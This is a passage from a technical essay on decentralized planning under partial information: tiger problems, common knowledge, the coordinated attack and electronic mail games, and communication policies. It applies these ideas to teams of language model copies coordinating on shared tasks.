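In March 2026 Mahajan wrote that results extending the approach to approximate beliefs are hard to scale to the standard test problems. He reported a different method in which each agent keeps a tiny fixed memory, sometimes a single bit, and the algorithm improves one rule at a time. On the two-agent tiger problem with ten steps, the plain version of this method scored 8.42, while the best known methods reach 15.18. The score rose to 13.76 when the algorithm began by overweighting good outcomes and gradually stopped doing so. This seems to help the search get past rules that no agent can improve alone, the trap described in the previous section. Over 100 steps, the method still fell well short of the best known methods, scoring 120 against their 171.

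The local information of a language model copy is a context of thousands of words, so there are too many possible prescriptions to list or compare. A usable rule has to group what a copy might see into a few categories, such as "a test failed" or "the file has changed since I read it", and assign an action to each. The theory then applies to this simplified version of the problem, and the team loses any information the categories leave out.

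### The two doors, solved

At the doors the only common information is that both arrangements are equally likely. Of the coordinator's 81 pairs of prescriptions, three kinds are serious candidates. If both copies wait, the team gets −2. If both open one agreed door whatever they hear, it averages −15. If each opens the door its own hint favours, and hints are right with probability q, the average is

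20q² − 50(1 − q)² − 200q(1 − q) = 170q² − 100q − 50.

The last term on the left is the penalty of 100 times the chance that the hints conflict.

| Accuracy q | Lone agent, best choice | Pair, each follows its own hint | Pair, both wait | Pair with pooled hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −1.0 | −36.7 | −2 | 4.5 |
| 0.85 | 9.5 | −12.2 | −2 | 12.8 |
| 0.90 | 13.0 | −2.3 | −2 | 15.3 |
| 0.95 | 16.5 | 8.4 | −2 | 17.7 |

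The pair should wait if q is below about 0.90, whereas the lone agent's threshold is 0.69. Between those figures, each copy has enough evidence to justify opening a door if it were alone, but the best joint policy is for both to wait. Most of this gap remains if the flat penalty for a mismatch is replaced with the published payoffs for an agent that opens a door while the other listens (9 for the treasure, −101 for the tiger). Waiting is then best up to about 0.89. From there to about 0.91, the copies do best to agree on one door, say the right one. Each copy opens that door if its own hint favours it and otherwise waits. Above 0.91, each should follow its own hint.

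In the last column, the copies exchange hints before they act and open a door only when the hints agree. This is worth 6.5 more than waiting at q = 0.7 and 14.8 more at q = 0.85. The team should be willing to sacrifice up to that much payoff for a reliable message.

Dynamic programming leads to the same advice when sharing takes time. Suppose q is 0.85, opening any door ends the game, and if both copies wait, their hints enter the shared record before a second and final decision. The calculation starts with that second decision. If the hints agree, both copies open the favoured door, and if they conflict, both wait, so the decision is worth 12.8 on average. Waiting first lets the copies act on shared information and earns −2 + 12.8 = 10.8 on average, while following the hints at once earns −12.2.

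Suppose the common information favours one door. The shared prompt contains a report that puts the treasure on the right with probability p, and the hints are 95 per cent accurate. If each copy follows its own hint, the team averages 8.4 whatever p is, because the hints are equally reliable wherever the treasure lies. If both copies open the right-hand door whatever their hints, the team averages 70p − 50. The second plan is better when p exceeds about 0.83.

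When p = 0.85, a copy whose hint points left should believe, by Bayes' rule, that the treasure is on the left with probability 77 per cent. A lone agent with that belief would open the left-hand door, but the copy should open the right-hand door because the other copy will open it whatever hint it gets. Joining the other copy there earns about −34 on average, while doing anything else earns −100. If the report were slightly weaker, with p = 0.8, a copy with the same hint should open the left-hand door.

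A weaker report would therefore have changed how the copy used its hint, even though the hint would have been just as reliable. Under the best joint policy, common information determines how each copy uses its local information, including whether it uses it at all. So a copy has to consider the common information as well as its own confidence when deciding what to do.

### Information that costs nothing to drop

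A copy loses nothing by ignoring its hint when q is 0.85, because waiting is the best joint policy there. But this depends on the payoffs and the quality of the hints. At q = 0.95, two copies that ignored their hints and waited would give up 10.4 on average.

Agents can safely drop other information whatever the payoffs. In *Optimal Communication and Control Strategies in a Cooperative Multiagent MDP Problem*, Sudhakara, Kartik and colleagues (2024) study two agents that each see only their own local state. At every step, the agents decide whether to attempt an exchange of states, which carries a penalty and may fail, and then choose their actions. The team's loss can depend on both agents' states and actions in any way. Sudhakara and colleagues prove that each agent can forget all its past states and actions and keep only its present state and the common record, without making the team do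 worse.

An agent doesn't need its past if it has its present state and the common record. The present state already contains everything relevant to predicting the agent's own future. Once the common record is given, the agent's history doesn't help predict the other agent either, because in this model each agent's state depends only on its own previous state, its own action and its own random disturbances. The proof fixes an arbitrary strategy for the other agent and shows that the remaining agent faces an ordinary one-agent problem, in which the present state and the common record are enough. This is true for every strategy the other agent might use, so it is true for the best one.

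The common record can be shortened too. Nayyar and colleagues show that copies need it only to compute the belief π_t, so two records that lead to the same belief call for the same prescriptions. Copies can safely replace the record with the belief only if they all do so together, because if one copy's rule still depended on some trivial detail of the record, the others would have to keep track of that detail to predict what that copy would do.

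Copies of a language model often fail to meet the independence condition. Two copies that read parts of the same code base see related things, so what one read an hour ago may help it guess what the other has since found. Mahajan and Mannan note that their argument for forgetting old contents of the store no longer holds if packets tend to arrive at both devices together. A copy should therefore be slower to discard old observations when they bear on what its teammates are likely to know.

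### Information that is nearly shared

The coordinator's method requires a clear distinction between common and local information. This distinction is harder to draw when messages can get lost, because a copy may know something without knowing whether the others know it. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) arrange the ways a group can know a fact in levels. At the lowest level, the members could work out the fact by pooling what they know. At the next level, someone knows it, then everyone knows it, and so on up to common knowledge.

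A puzzle they discuss shows why the upper levels matter. Two children, Alice and Bob, both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already knew. He then asks repeatedly whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no the first time. Alice then reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and answered yes, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons likewise. If the father had told each child privately, without the other noticing, neither could have worked out that they were muddy, because each would have known the fact without knowing that the other knew it.

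In the coordinated attack problem, which Halpern and Moses credit to Gray, two generals cannot act without common knowledge. Their divisions are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone is defeated. The generals can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture the messengers. The first general sends "attack at dawn" but will not attack without knowing that the message arrived. The second sends a confirmation but will not attack without knowing that the confirmation arrived, and so on. However many messages get through, the sender of the last one doesn't know whether it arrived.

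Halpern and Moses prove that when generals attack under a correct plan, it must be common knowledge that they are attacking. *Common knowledge revisited* recounts their proof that, when delivery is not guaranteed, messages cannot create common knowledge that would not have existed without them. Together these results rule out a coordinated attack. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* notes that the puzzle assumes the generals have no initial plan. If they had agreed before parting to attack on the first clear morning, and both could see the sky, they would need no messengers.

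Copies of a model are better off than the generals in this respect. Halpern and Moses note that facts put into processors before they join a system can be common knowledge, and the weights and a shared prompt are such facts. They add that when processors' knowledge rests entirely on one shared memory, whatever one of them knows is common knowledge. This does not hold for copies that also have private contexts and read a shared file at different times.

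### The electronic mail game

The generals insist on never attacking alone. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) replaces that absolute requirement with payoffs, so a player can accept a small risk if it is worth taking. Two players each choose whether to hold or act. M is the gain from coordinating on the right choice, and L is the loss from acting alone, which is larger than M.

| What the players do | Ordinary state | Special state |
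|---|---|---|
| Both hold | M each | 0 each |
| Both act | 0 each | M each |
| One acts alone | −L for that player, 0 for the other | −L for that player, 0 for the other |

Only the first player sees which state holds. If it is the special one, her computer automatically sends a message to the second player's computer. The two computers then automatically confirm each message they receive, including confirmations, until one is lost. Each message has a small probability e of being lost. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer sent, and chooses an action.

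The players never act, no matter how many messages they exchange. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* works through the case where M is 2, L is 4 and the special state has probability 0.49.

The first player holds in the ordinary state. A second player who has received nothing should also hold, since the state is much more likely to be ordinary than to be special with the message lost. If the first player has sent one message and received no confirmation, either her message failed, which has probability e, or it arrived and the confirmation failed, which has probability (1 − e)e. Given that she received no confirmation, the first case is slightly more likely, with probability 1/(2 − e), and in that case the second player is holding. She therefore holds, because acting would give her an expected payoff of less than −4 × ½ + 2 × ½ = −1, while holding gives her 0.

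A second player who has sent one confirmation and received no reply reasons the same way. His confirmation probably failed, and he has worked out that a first player without a confirmation holds, so he holds too. The same reasoning applies after every further message, so players who have exchanged a million messages still hold, although both know that the state is special and that acting together would be better for both. Rubinstein concludes that a large finite number of layers of "I know that you know" can lead to very different behaviour from common knowledge.

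Copies of a model with a shared payoff need not end up here. Add the two players' payoffs together, so that acting together in the special state earns 2M and acting alone costs L. Suppose the agreed rule is that the informed copy acts whenever the state is special, and the other acts if it has received at least one message. The informed copy has sent its message and no confirmation has come. The odds that the message arrived, against its having failed, are (1 − e) to 1. With those odds as weights, its options compare as follows:

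- acting is worth 2M(1 − e) − L;
- holding is worth −L(1 − e), because if the message arrived the other copy is acting alone.

Acting is better when 2M(1 − e) is greater than Le. With M = 2 and L = 4, that is true whenever messages arrive more often than not. For a player who cares only about her own payoff, acting is better only if M(1 − e) − L is greater than 0, and it is always negative. She leaves out the other player's gain when both act and his loss if she holds and he acts alone. When messages rarely fail, counting his loss would be enough to stop the unravelling at the first step.

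Further confirmations would not help the team either. With e = 0.1, the agreed rule earns 2M(1 − e) − Le = 3.2 on average in the special state. If the informed copy waits for a confirmation before acting, the team earns 2.88, and if the other copy then also waits for a reply, it earns 2.59. Each required confirmation multiplies the value by 1 − e because it adds another message that can fail, and one copy is still left unsure whether the last message arrived.

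But adding up the payoffs does not guarantee the good outcome. If the informed copy expects the other to hold no matter what arrives, it should hold too, since acting alone would lose L. "Both always hold" is therefore person-by-person optimal even for a team. The copies have to choose the better rule together and in advance, and the coordinator's role is to make that joint choice.

The failure rate the team can tolerate depends on the stakes. The condition is equivalent to e < 2M/(2M + L), so raising L from 4 to 100 cuts the tolerable failure rate from 50 per cent to under 4 per cent. The generals are the limiting case, where acting alone is so bad that the team cannot tolerate any failure rate above zero.

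Even between players with separate payoffs, the paralysis depends on replies being automatic. Binmore and Samuelson (2001), in *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game*, made messages voluntary and costly, and found several equilibria. In one, the players ignore messages. In another, the informed player sends a single message and they coordinate if it gets through. Coles and Shorrer, in *Correlation in the Multiplayer Electronic Mail Game*, found that parties may also be able to coordinate when their messages tend to arrive or fail together. A post on a board that all copies read is closer to this case than separate messages are, since any copy that sees the post has good reason to think the others can see it too.

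### When copies compute the same answer

Having each member do the coordinator's calculation alone works only if they all get the same result. They will if they use an exact algorithm with a fixed way of breaking ties. Zhang and colleagues use an approximate algorithm, in which each agent explores possible futures by random simulation. They give all the agents the same random seed, so every agent makes the same random choices, builds the same search tree and arrives at the same joint prescription.

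Language model copies normally generate their text independently, so two copies that both ask "what would a coordinator tell us to do?" may settle on different plans, especially when several plans look about equally good. Always picking the most likely next piece of text would remove the randomness, but it would make their answers match only if the copies had the same context, and each copy's context also includes its own local information. Each copy is supposed to ignore that information when working out the coordinator's plan, but a copy that has spent an hour on an alarming log file may find it hard to reason as though it had never seen it. Tests have shown that the context around a question can change a model's verdict.

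Even a small chance of disagreement can make the copies do much worse. If the hints at the doors are 95 per cent accurate, the coordinator would have both copies follow them, for an average of 8.4. But if each copy independently has a 5 per cent chance of concluding that the plan is to wait, the average falls to about −1.9. They would do almost as well by both waiting every time, which needs no calculation. Copies that are unsure of reaching the same answer therefore have a reason to prefer a simple rule to a better one that they might work out differently.

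A more direct remedy is for one copy, or the person who set up the team, to work out the prescriptions once and put them in the prompt or instruction file that every copy loads. These rules are then common information, so it no longer matters whether every copy would have derived them. Each copy still has to judge which case it is in. Two copies could agree that a "serious fault" calls for stopping work but disagree about whether a particular fault is serious. Rules are therefore safer if they refer to things a copy can check, such as a failed test.

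The copies must also keep sharing the information they started with. Nayyar and colleagues warn that their results fail if the shared memory loses old contents, because the belief can then no longer be updated from one step to the next. Software that summarises a long context can cause this problem if two copies end up with different summaries of the same shared history. Halpern and Moses offer a less strict standard. It can be safe to treat something as common knowledge when strictly it isn't, as long as nothing the processors ever encounter will contradict the assumption. An instruction file meets that standard while it stays unchanged. If someone edits it halfway through a job, copies that started before the edit may follow a different version from those that started after it, with each copy believing that everyone has the same version.

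## Acting only on what everyone knows, and looser rules

The coordinator lets each copy act on its local information, as long as everyone knows the rule it follows. A stricter approach drops these rules and lets no agent act on an observation until the whole team has it. *Reasoning About Joint Beliefs for Execution-Time Communication Decisions* (Roth, Simmons and Veloso, 2005) proposed this approach, and *Execution-Time Communication Decisions for Coordination of Multi-Agent Teams* (Roth, 2007) set it out in full.

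The approach guarantees strict coordination, meaning that every agent always knows which joint action the team is taking. The coordinator's rules do not guarantee this, because agents that know one another's rules may still be unable to predict one another's actions.

Roth gives two reasons for the stricter standard. Agents that act on different information may clash, and they may misjudge the state of the world. Each outcome depends on the whole team's actions, so an agent that guesses wrongly about what its teammates did will misread what it observes afterwards. For example, a copy that wrongly assumes another copy has updated a database will look for the cause of the next error in the wrong place.

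### Disregarding hints until everyone has them

Roth's main example is the full tiger problem, in which the two agents keep acting. When both listen, the team's payoff drops by 2 and each agent gets a new hint. When anyone opens a door, the tiger moves behind a random door and the game starts again. Roth uses the same payoffs as Nair and colleagues, but the hints are right only 70 per cent of the time, so a team that shared everything would wait for two agreeing hints before opening a door.

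An agent that listens twice and hears the tiger on the left both times is 84.5 per cent sure that it is there (0.7² divided by 0.7² + 0.3²). That is a reason to open the right-hand door, but whether the agent should do so depends on its teammate, as these values show. They include the team's expected future earnings.

| What the teammate will do | Value of opening the right-hand door | Value of doing what the teammate does |
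|---|---|---|
| Listen | 8.33 | 20.13 |
| Open the left-hand door | −83.62 | −22.70 |

The agent should therefore open the same door as its teammate, even if that door very probably hides the tiger. But it doesn't know what its teammate has heard, so it can't know which door its teammate would choose if both followed their own hints. Roth solves this by having both agents choose as if neither had heard anything.

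The agents can still reason about what they might have heard. Each agent builds a tree whose branches are the possible sequences of hints for the whole team. After one round of listening, the tree has four end points, or leaves.

| Hints | Probability | What the team would believe if it shared them |
|---|---|---|
| Both left | 0.29 | Tiger on the left, 84.5% |
| Left and right | 0.21 | Even odds |
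| Right and left | 0.21 | Even odds |
| Both right | 0.29 | Tiger on the right, 84.5% |

The tree depends only on the starting belief and the actions taken so far, so both agents build the same tree even if they heard different things. After a second round, it has 16 leaves.

Keeping only the average of these beliefs would be simpler, but it can lead to an action that suits none of them. Roth imagines a task in which action A is best when the team is fairly sure of the state, whichever state it is, and action B is best when it is unsure. If the team's pooled hints would make it 90 per cent sure one way or the other, A is right in both cases. But the average belief is 50 per cent, so a team using only the average would choose B.

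The agents therefore score each joint action on every leaf and weight the scores by the leaves' probabilities. Roth calls this rule Q-POMDP:

chosen action = the a that maximises Σ p_i Q(b_i, a),

where p_i is the probability of leaf i, b_i is the belief there, and Q(b_i, a) is the value of taking joint action a now and sharing every observation from the next step on. That last assumption makes Q easy to compute, because a team that shares everything is a single-agent problem. It also makes the rule short-sighted. The agents see no value in an action that would help them share information later, because they assume they are about to share everything anyway.

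In the tiger problem, listening beats opening a door together by 19 points after the first round. It also wins after every later round, because for each sequence of hints that points left, the tree has an equally likely one that points right, so the two doors always look equally good. Without communication, the team therefore listens for ever, however much each agent privately learns. Over the six steps that Roth used in tests, with later rewards discounted by 10 per cent a step, the team's total reward is −9.4.

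### When to speak

An agent's hints can influence the team only if it broadcasts them, so it needs a test for when a message is worth sending. In Roth's test, the agent first works out what the team will do if it stays silent. It then removes every branch of the tree that contradicts its own hints, which leaves the tree everyone would have if it shared them, and finds the best joint action on that pruned tree. It broadcasts its hints if this action is better than the one the team would otherwise take by more than the penalty for sending a message. It uses the pruned tree to value both actions because its hints are evidence about the tiger whether or not it shares them.

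After hearing "left" once, an agent finds that the best joint action is still to listen, so it sends nothing. If it hears "left" again, opening the right-hand door together becomes about 1.5 points better than listening, so the agent broadcasts both hints. The agents act only once neither has anything more to send. If the teammate heard one "left" and one "right", it has nothing to add, and they open the right-hand door. If the teammate heard "right" twice, it broadcasts those hints in reply, the hints cancel out, and both agents keep listening.

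Roth ran 20,000 trials of six steps each, with message costs left out of the rewards.

| How the agents communicate | Average reward | Messages per trial |
|---|---|---|
| After every observation | 7.14 | 10 |
| When the test tells them to | 5.31 | 1.77 |
| At random | −2.18 | 2.31 |
| Never | −9.4 | 0 |

The selective team closes most of the gap between silence and full sharing with less than a fifth of the messages. It scores 1.83 points below full sharing because an agent has to hear two agreeing hints before it speaks, whereas a team that shares everything can open a door as soon as both agents have heard the same hint once. With a penalty of more than about 0.22 points per message, the selective team would score higher. The timing of messages matters here, because the team that spoke at random sent more of them and did far worse.

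Even so, the messages are biased, because agents speak when their observations would change the plan and keep quiet when they support it. Suppose six copies are about to release a program, and one finds a failing test while the other five find nothing wrong. The one that found the failure has a reason to report it, but the other five may each consider their own evidence too weak to change the plan back, even if together it would show that the failure was a fluke. Roth calls this bias an open problem and notes that one can construct tasks in which the agents' test for when to speak does no better than speaking at random. The bias arises partly because the agents prune the tree only when they receive a message. Silence from an agent that would have reported bad news is also evidence, as it was for the devices sharing a channel, but these agents don't use it.

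The tree also grows fourfold with each silent round, so Roth replaced it with a sample of possible histories. Every agent used the same random numbers to draw its sample, so the samples matched. A sample of 500 was too small, because chance errors occasionally made one hint look like enough evidence and the agents opened a door too soon. They stayed coordinated even then, since they all had the same faulty sample.

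### Letting agents use what they have seen

Looser methods let agents act on hints they haven't shared. Gasparini, Norman and Kollingbaum compared three of these methods in *Observation-Based Multi-Agent Planning with Communication*.

MAOP-COMM, which Wu, Zilberstein and Chen published in 2011, is the closest to Roth's approach. All the agents keep an identical pool of possible team histories and use person-by-person search to work out a rule for each agent from it. They start the search from the same random rules, so they all reach the same result. Gasparini and colleagues class this as strict coordination, but it is the coordinator's method on a small scale, because an agent's action can still depend on what it has seen. They consider it a weakness that each agent has to plan for every history it might have had, even though it knows which one it had.

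In BaGa-S, which Chechetka and Sycara published in 2007, an agent discards the histories that conflict with its own observations. It predicts what its teammates will do in each remaining history, and then chooses the one action that works best on average given those predictions. The agents are left with different pools of histories, so their predictions can be wrong, and the method does not correct them.

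Gasparini and colleagues' own method, OB-MAP, works like BaGa-S but predicts teammates' actions more carefully. A BaGa-S agent predicts its teammate's action in each history as though the teammate knew that history in full. An OB-MAP agent takes into account that several histories may look the same to the teammate, which must then act the same way in all of them. This makes a difference only in teams of three or more, because in a team of two, the histories consistent with one agent's observations all look different to the other.

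BaGa-S and OB-MAP also differ in how they merge similar histories to save memory. BaGa-S merges histories that imply similar beliefs about the world and keeps the average of those beliefs. OB-MAP also requires that the histories imply similar beliefs for each teammate, and it keeps one actual set of beliefs from the group instead of an average.

Gasparini and colleagues tested the methods on three two-agent tasks, with 100 runs of 100 steps each. They ran MAOP-COMM and OB-MAP both without messages and with free messages.

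| Task | MAOP-COMM, silent | BaGa-S, silent | OB-MAP, silent | MAOP-COMM, free messages | OB-MAP, free messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | −207.0 | −174.1 | −128.8 | −62.9 | 207.3 |
| Meeting on a grid | 15.6 | 6.9 | 21.5 | 25.4 | 25.3 |
| Mars rover | 43.5 | 110.0 | 141.9 | 150.9 | 284.6 |

Without messages, BaGa-S beats MAOP-COMM on the tiger and Mars rover tasks but loses on the grid.

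In the tiger problem, listening at every step would score about −200, so MAOP-COMM does no better than a team that never opens a door. The opportunistic agents do better because their hints are about the same tiger. The more hints each agent hears, the more likely the agents are to favour the same door, even though they never share what they hear.

The Mars rovers run experiments at several sites. Some experiments need both rovers, but others need only one with the right tool, so a rover that acts on what it has seen can often earn some reward without knowing where the other is. This is riskier, because the scores vary more, with a standard deviation of about 62 for both opportunistic methods and 16 for MAOP-COMM.

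On the grid, two agents have to meet in either the top-left or the bottom-right corner, and each gets only unreliable readings of the walls around it. Those readings help an agent work out where it is, but not which corner its teammate is heading for. Gasparini and colleagues attribute BaGa-S's low score to this need for tighter coordination.

But OB-MAP's score casts doubt on that explanation. OB-MAP is just as opportunistic as BaGa-S, and with two agents the methods differ only in how they merge histories, yet OB-MAP beats the strict method on the grid by nearly six points. BaGa-S probably fails there because it merges a history in which both agents think they are near the top-left corner with one in which only one of them does, and so loses the information needed to predict where the other agent will go. Keeping averages may also hurt its score, for the reason Roth gave. The grid result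 is therefore weak evidence for ignoring local information, and better evidence for keeping track of what a teammate is likely to believe.

The three-agent tests support this. In a tiger problem without messages, BaGa-S scored −299.6 and OB-MAP scored −267.5. When BaGa-S used OB-MAP's way of merging histories, it scored −303.0 because its agents listened at every step and never opened a door. The paper attributes BaGa-S's worse results to its assumption that every other agent knows the true joint belief. A copy could easily make the same mistake if it read an important log file and predicted its teammates' actions as if they had read it too.

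In the tiger and Mars rover tasks, free messages help OB-MAP more than MAOP-COMM, probably because the two methods have different reasons for sending them. On the grid, free messages help MAOP-COMM more, and the two methods score about the same. A MAOP-COMM agent communicates when it observes something very unlikely given the shared pool of information. An OB-MAP agent estimates how much better the team would do if everyone pooled what they know, and calls for an exchange if the gain exceeds the penalty for communicating. In the tiger problem with a penalty of 5 per exchange, MAOP-COMM still communicated about 24 times a run, as often as when messages were free, and scored −185.3. OB-MAP cut its exchanges from 36 to 8 and scored −6.7. A copy should likewise report what would change the team's plan, which may not be what surprised it most. OB-MAP's estimate is also incomplete, because it leaves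 out what teammates would learn from the agent making it.

Kaufman and Roberts (2010) had already studied this trade-off in a workshop paper, *Coordination vs. information in multi-agent decision processes*. Gasparini and colleagues object that the paper covers only tasks with uniform transition probabilities, in which every next state is equally likely. An agent therefore can't use what it observes now to predict the future. This makes local information of little use, so the choice of tasks favours coordination.

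### Agreeing on an inferior plan

Strict methods ensure that agents choose the same joint action, but not that they choose a good one. *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs* (Shimron and Indelman, 2025) treats these as separate goals. Agents are action-consistent if they all select the same joint action, and optimally action-consistent if it is also the one they would select if they pooled all their observations.

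In one example, two robots are checking a grid of cells for fire. Each has looked at its own cell and is fairly sure it is empty, but neither has told the other. Each is therefore most uncertain about the other's cell, so both conclude that they should swap places. They agree on this plan, but it is a poor one, because between them they have already checked both cells and neither has looked at a third cell below. If they had pooled their readings, both would have moved down to inspect the third cell.

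Copies could easily do the same. Two copies that have each reviewed one of three files might both propose swapping files for a second look and take their agreement as a sign that the plan is sound, even though nobody has opened the third file.

In earlier work by the same research group, each robot made sure that the others would choose the same plan, but it based that plan on what it knew itself. Shimron and Indelman's robots instead work out what the team would do if it had every robot's readings. Each robot lists the readings its teammate might have taken, finds the best joint plan for each possibility, and adds up the probability that each plan is the best. If the leading plan's probability passes a set threshold, the robot adopts that plan. Otherwise, it asks to communicate. It then repeats the calculation from its teammate's point of view to estimate how likely the teammate is to choose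 the same plan.

In a test on a grid of four cells, two robots had each taken a reading of the same cell and found it empty. The readings were 75 per cent accurate. One such reading left that cell more uncertain than the cell below, so robots that relied only on their own evidence went to inspect it again. Shimron and Indelman's robots also considered what the other had probably seen, and both went to the cell below without communicating. Given all the evidence, this was the better plan, with a score of −1.31 against −1.37, although it looked very slightly worse on each robot's own evidence.

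The method loses Roth's guarantee, because the robots are only likely to agree. On a grid of 16 cells, they chose different plans in 25 per cent of planning sessions, compared with 50 per cent for robots that never communicated. Judged on all the evidence, they scored −7.45, against −7.55 for the earlier method and −7.44 for robots that shared everything. These differences are small compared with the spread of about 0.4 in each score, and both grids are tiny. The fire example is more convincing as a counterexample than the scores are as evidence for the new method.

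### Sharing suggestions instead of observations

Agents can come close to full sharing without sending any observations. In *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2026), each agent tells the others only which joint action it would choose. The receiver knows the sender's policy, so it can rule out every belief that would have led to a different suggestion, much as you can infer that a friend who suggests a restaurant probably believes it is open.

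Asmar and Kochenderfer tried this on the standard version of the tiger problem. They report all the figures in this table except the one for constant listening, which is calculated from the payoffs.

| What the two agents do | Discounted reward |
|---|---|
| Each follows its own hints, as if the other would go along | −68.1 |
| Both always listen | about −20 |
| Best reported joint policy without messages | 13.5 |
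| One agent's hints decide for both | 34.3 |
| Both send suggestions | 58.5 |
| Both share everything | 59.5 |

The first three rows compare policies without communication. Ignoring all the hints scores much better than having each agent follow its own, but a well-chosen joint policy that uses the hints scores more than 30 points higher still. Roth's agents cannot find that policy because, under the strict rule, they never let a hint affect what they do unless they exchange messages.

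In the fourth row, the team ignores half of its information and still does far better than any silent team, because one agent decides and the other obeys, so they never clash. Copies would do this by appointing a leader and following its decisions even when their own evidence favors a different choice. This is crude, but it needs only one reliable channel and no shared calculation.

In the door task, suggestions score within a point of full sharing because an agent would recommend opening a door under only a few beliefs, so the suggestion reveals a lot about what it believes. Suggestions reveal less when the same action suits many beliefs. In a Mars rover task with an unknown starting state, suggestions earned 19.8 and full sharing 23.9. The tests also assumed that messages always arrive and that receivers know the sender's policy exactly. Copies of one model come closer to meeting the second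 assumption, but if a copy's context has changed its judgement, the others will misread its suggestions.

### Plans that depend less on messages

All of these methods take the task as given and specify how agents should handle information they can't share. It is sometimes possible to choose a plan in which that information hardly matters. *Planning Not to Talk* (Karabag, Neary and Topcu, 2022) gives the example of two robots that have to cross a ridge without coming too close to each other. The shortest route for both runs through the lower valley, where they have to take turns. The route through the upper valley passes a lake that a robot might fall into.

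If the robots can always communicate, the best plan is for both to use the lower valley, which succeeds 99 per cent of the time. When communication fails, each robot keeps going by simulating where the other has probably gone and what it would do next. The other robot may actually be somewhere else, so the success rate falls to 82 per cent. Karabag and colleagues' alternative plan sends one robot through each valley and succeeds 97 per cent of the time, with or without communication.

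They find such plans by penalising dependence between the agents, which they measure by total correlation:

C = Σ H(X_i) − H(X).

Here X_i is the path of agent i, X is the paths of all the agents together, and H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. C is zero when each agent's path tells you nothing about the others' paths, and it grows as they depend more on one another. If a plan succeeds with probability v when messages get through, its success without them is at least

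v − √(1 − e^(−C)).

When C is zero, losing communication does no harm. As C rises, the guarantee weakens quickly. C has to be about 0.01 or less to guarantee a drop of no more than ten percentage points, and at C = 1 the bound already allows a drop of 80 points. Real losses can be much smaller than the bound, so it is more useful for designing plans than for predicting losses.

A robot alone in its valley can respond to anything it sees there, because its teammate's plan doesn't depend on its movements. Copies of an AI agent can likewise divide a job so that the parts depend on each other as little as possible, and accept a slightly worse division if it spares them from having to take turns. The robots gained a lot from this approach because the independent plan was only two points worse to begin with. The gain would be smaller for a job that can't be split so cleanly.

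Agents can also create common information without sending messages by all watching the same thing. In the simulations in *Communications-free Collective Intelligence Via Allocentric Belief* (Mehlman, Mulchandani and colleagues, 2026), team members could not communicate and could observe only one other actor at a time. They all watched a single outsider that reacted to the team, such as the prey they were hunting, and a trained network inferred the team's positions from the outsider's behaviour. The hunters succeeded in 92.0 per cent of trials, against 13.3 per cent for teams whose members each watched whatever they needed to. In a simulated market, the rates were 97.5 and 38.3 per cent.

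These gaps probably overstate the benefit of a shared view, because the two kinds of team also used different methods to fill in what they couldn't see. Only the teams watching the outsider had a network trained to do this. The study also didn't test what happens when the outsider tries to mislead its watchers, since the outsider followed a fixed policy. That risk matters because if every agent relies on one source, whoever controls it can deceive the whole team at once.

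### Whether the benchmarks test coordination

How much we can conclude from these scores depends on whether the tasks actually require agents to combine what they know. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) checked this for 37 scenarios commonly used to train teams by trial and error. They trained agents with and without memory, and measured how well one agent's observations predicted what another would do.

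Only 43 per cent of the scenarios needed memory for a high score. In the rest, agents did just as well by reacting to what they currently saw. Agents commonly coordinated, but often by matching actions within a single step rather than by responding to what a teammate had done earlier. This fixed habit may fail with an unfamiliar partner. Only one benchmark suite, a set of simple games with moving particles, passed all four of the study's checks in every scenario, so a high score on the others is poor evidence that a team can handle divided information. Tessera and colleagues examined agents trained with two standard algorithms, and a better learner might still find uses for memory that these agents missed.

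Some of the older planning problems have the same weakness. Asmar and Kochenderfer found that in a problem where agents share a broadcast channel, using only one agent's observations scored 9.4, the same as sharing all observations. Similarly, in Roth's results on a version of this problem, agents that sent messages at random did as well as those that shared everything.

The three tasks in Gasparini and colleagues' comparison are better tests, because each agent has information that the team needs and a method that wastes it scores lower. When Asmar and Kochenderfer let one agent's observations decide for both, the reward fell from 59.5 to 34.3 in the tiger problem, from 5.8 to 3.6 in the grid meeting task and from 29.0 to 24.4 in the Mars rover task.

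## Choosing one policy for all copies or one act for oneself

A team can agree on a joint policy before its members see anything, but each copy acts later, when what it has seen may make a different action look better. Decision theorists disagree about whether the copy should then take the action that looks best given everything it now knows, or the one it would have wanted every copy to take before any of them had learned anything.

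### Psy-Kosh's problem

The best-known example began as a story about copies by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. An unknown digit of pi decides, like a coin toss, whether 18 of 20 copies of you wake up in green rooms or only 2 do, and the rest wake up in red rooms. The copies in green rooms are then asked whether to pay $1 to every copy in a green room and take $3 from every copy in a red one. A copy in a green room that treats the colour of its room as evidence is 90 per cent sure that most of the rooms are green, so it expects a yes to gain the copies $5.60 in total. Before anyone wakes up, however, the policy of saying yes has an expected loss of $20. Yudkowsky took this as an argument against anthropic updating, in which observers treat facts about their own existence and situation as evidence.

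The LessWrong user Psy-Kosh replied in a comment, *Actually... how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?*, that the copying was unnecessary. Twenty ordinary people could each draw a marble from a bucket that holds either 18 green and 2 red marbles or the reverse, and anyone who drew a green one would face the same conflict. If the story was an argument against updating, it therefore applied to updating in general, not only to cases with copies.

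*Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem* restates the puzzle with simpler numbers. Ten people who care about the same charity go into separate rooms, and someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, one of them at random becomes a decider, and if it lands tails, nine do. Each person learns only their own status, and each decider then says "yea" or "nay".

| What the deciders say | Donation on heads | Donation on tails |
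|---|---|---|
| All yea | 100 | 1,000 |
| All nay | 700 | 700 |
| They disagree | – | 0 |

If the ten could talk beforehand, they would agree on nay, because yea is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 550 and nay is worth 700. But once a person learns that they are a decider, they can argue as follows:

1. I was nine times as likely to become a decider on tails as on heads, so the coin landed tails with probability 90 per cent.
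2. The other deciders know what I know and reason as I do, so they will give the same answer as me.
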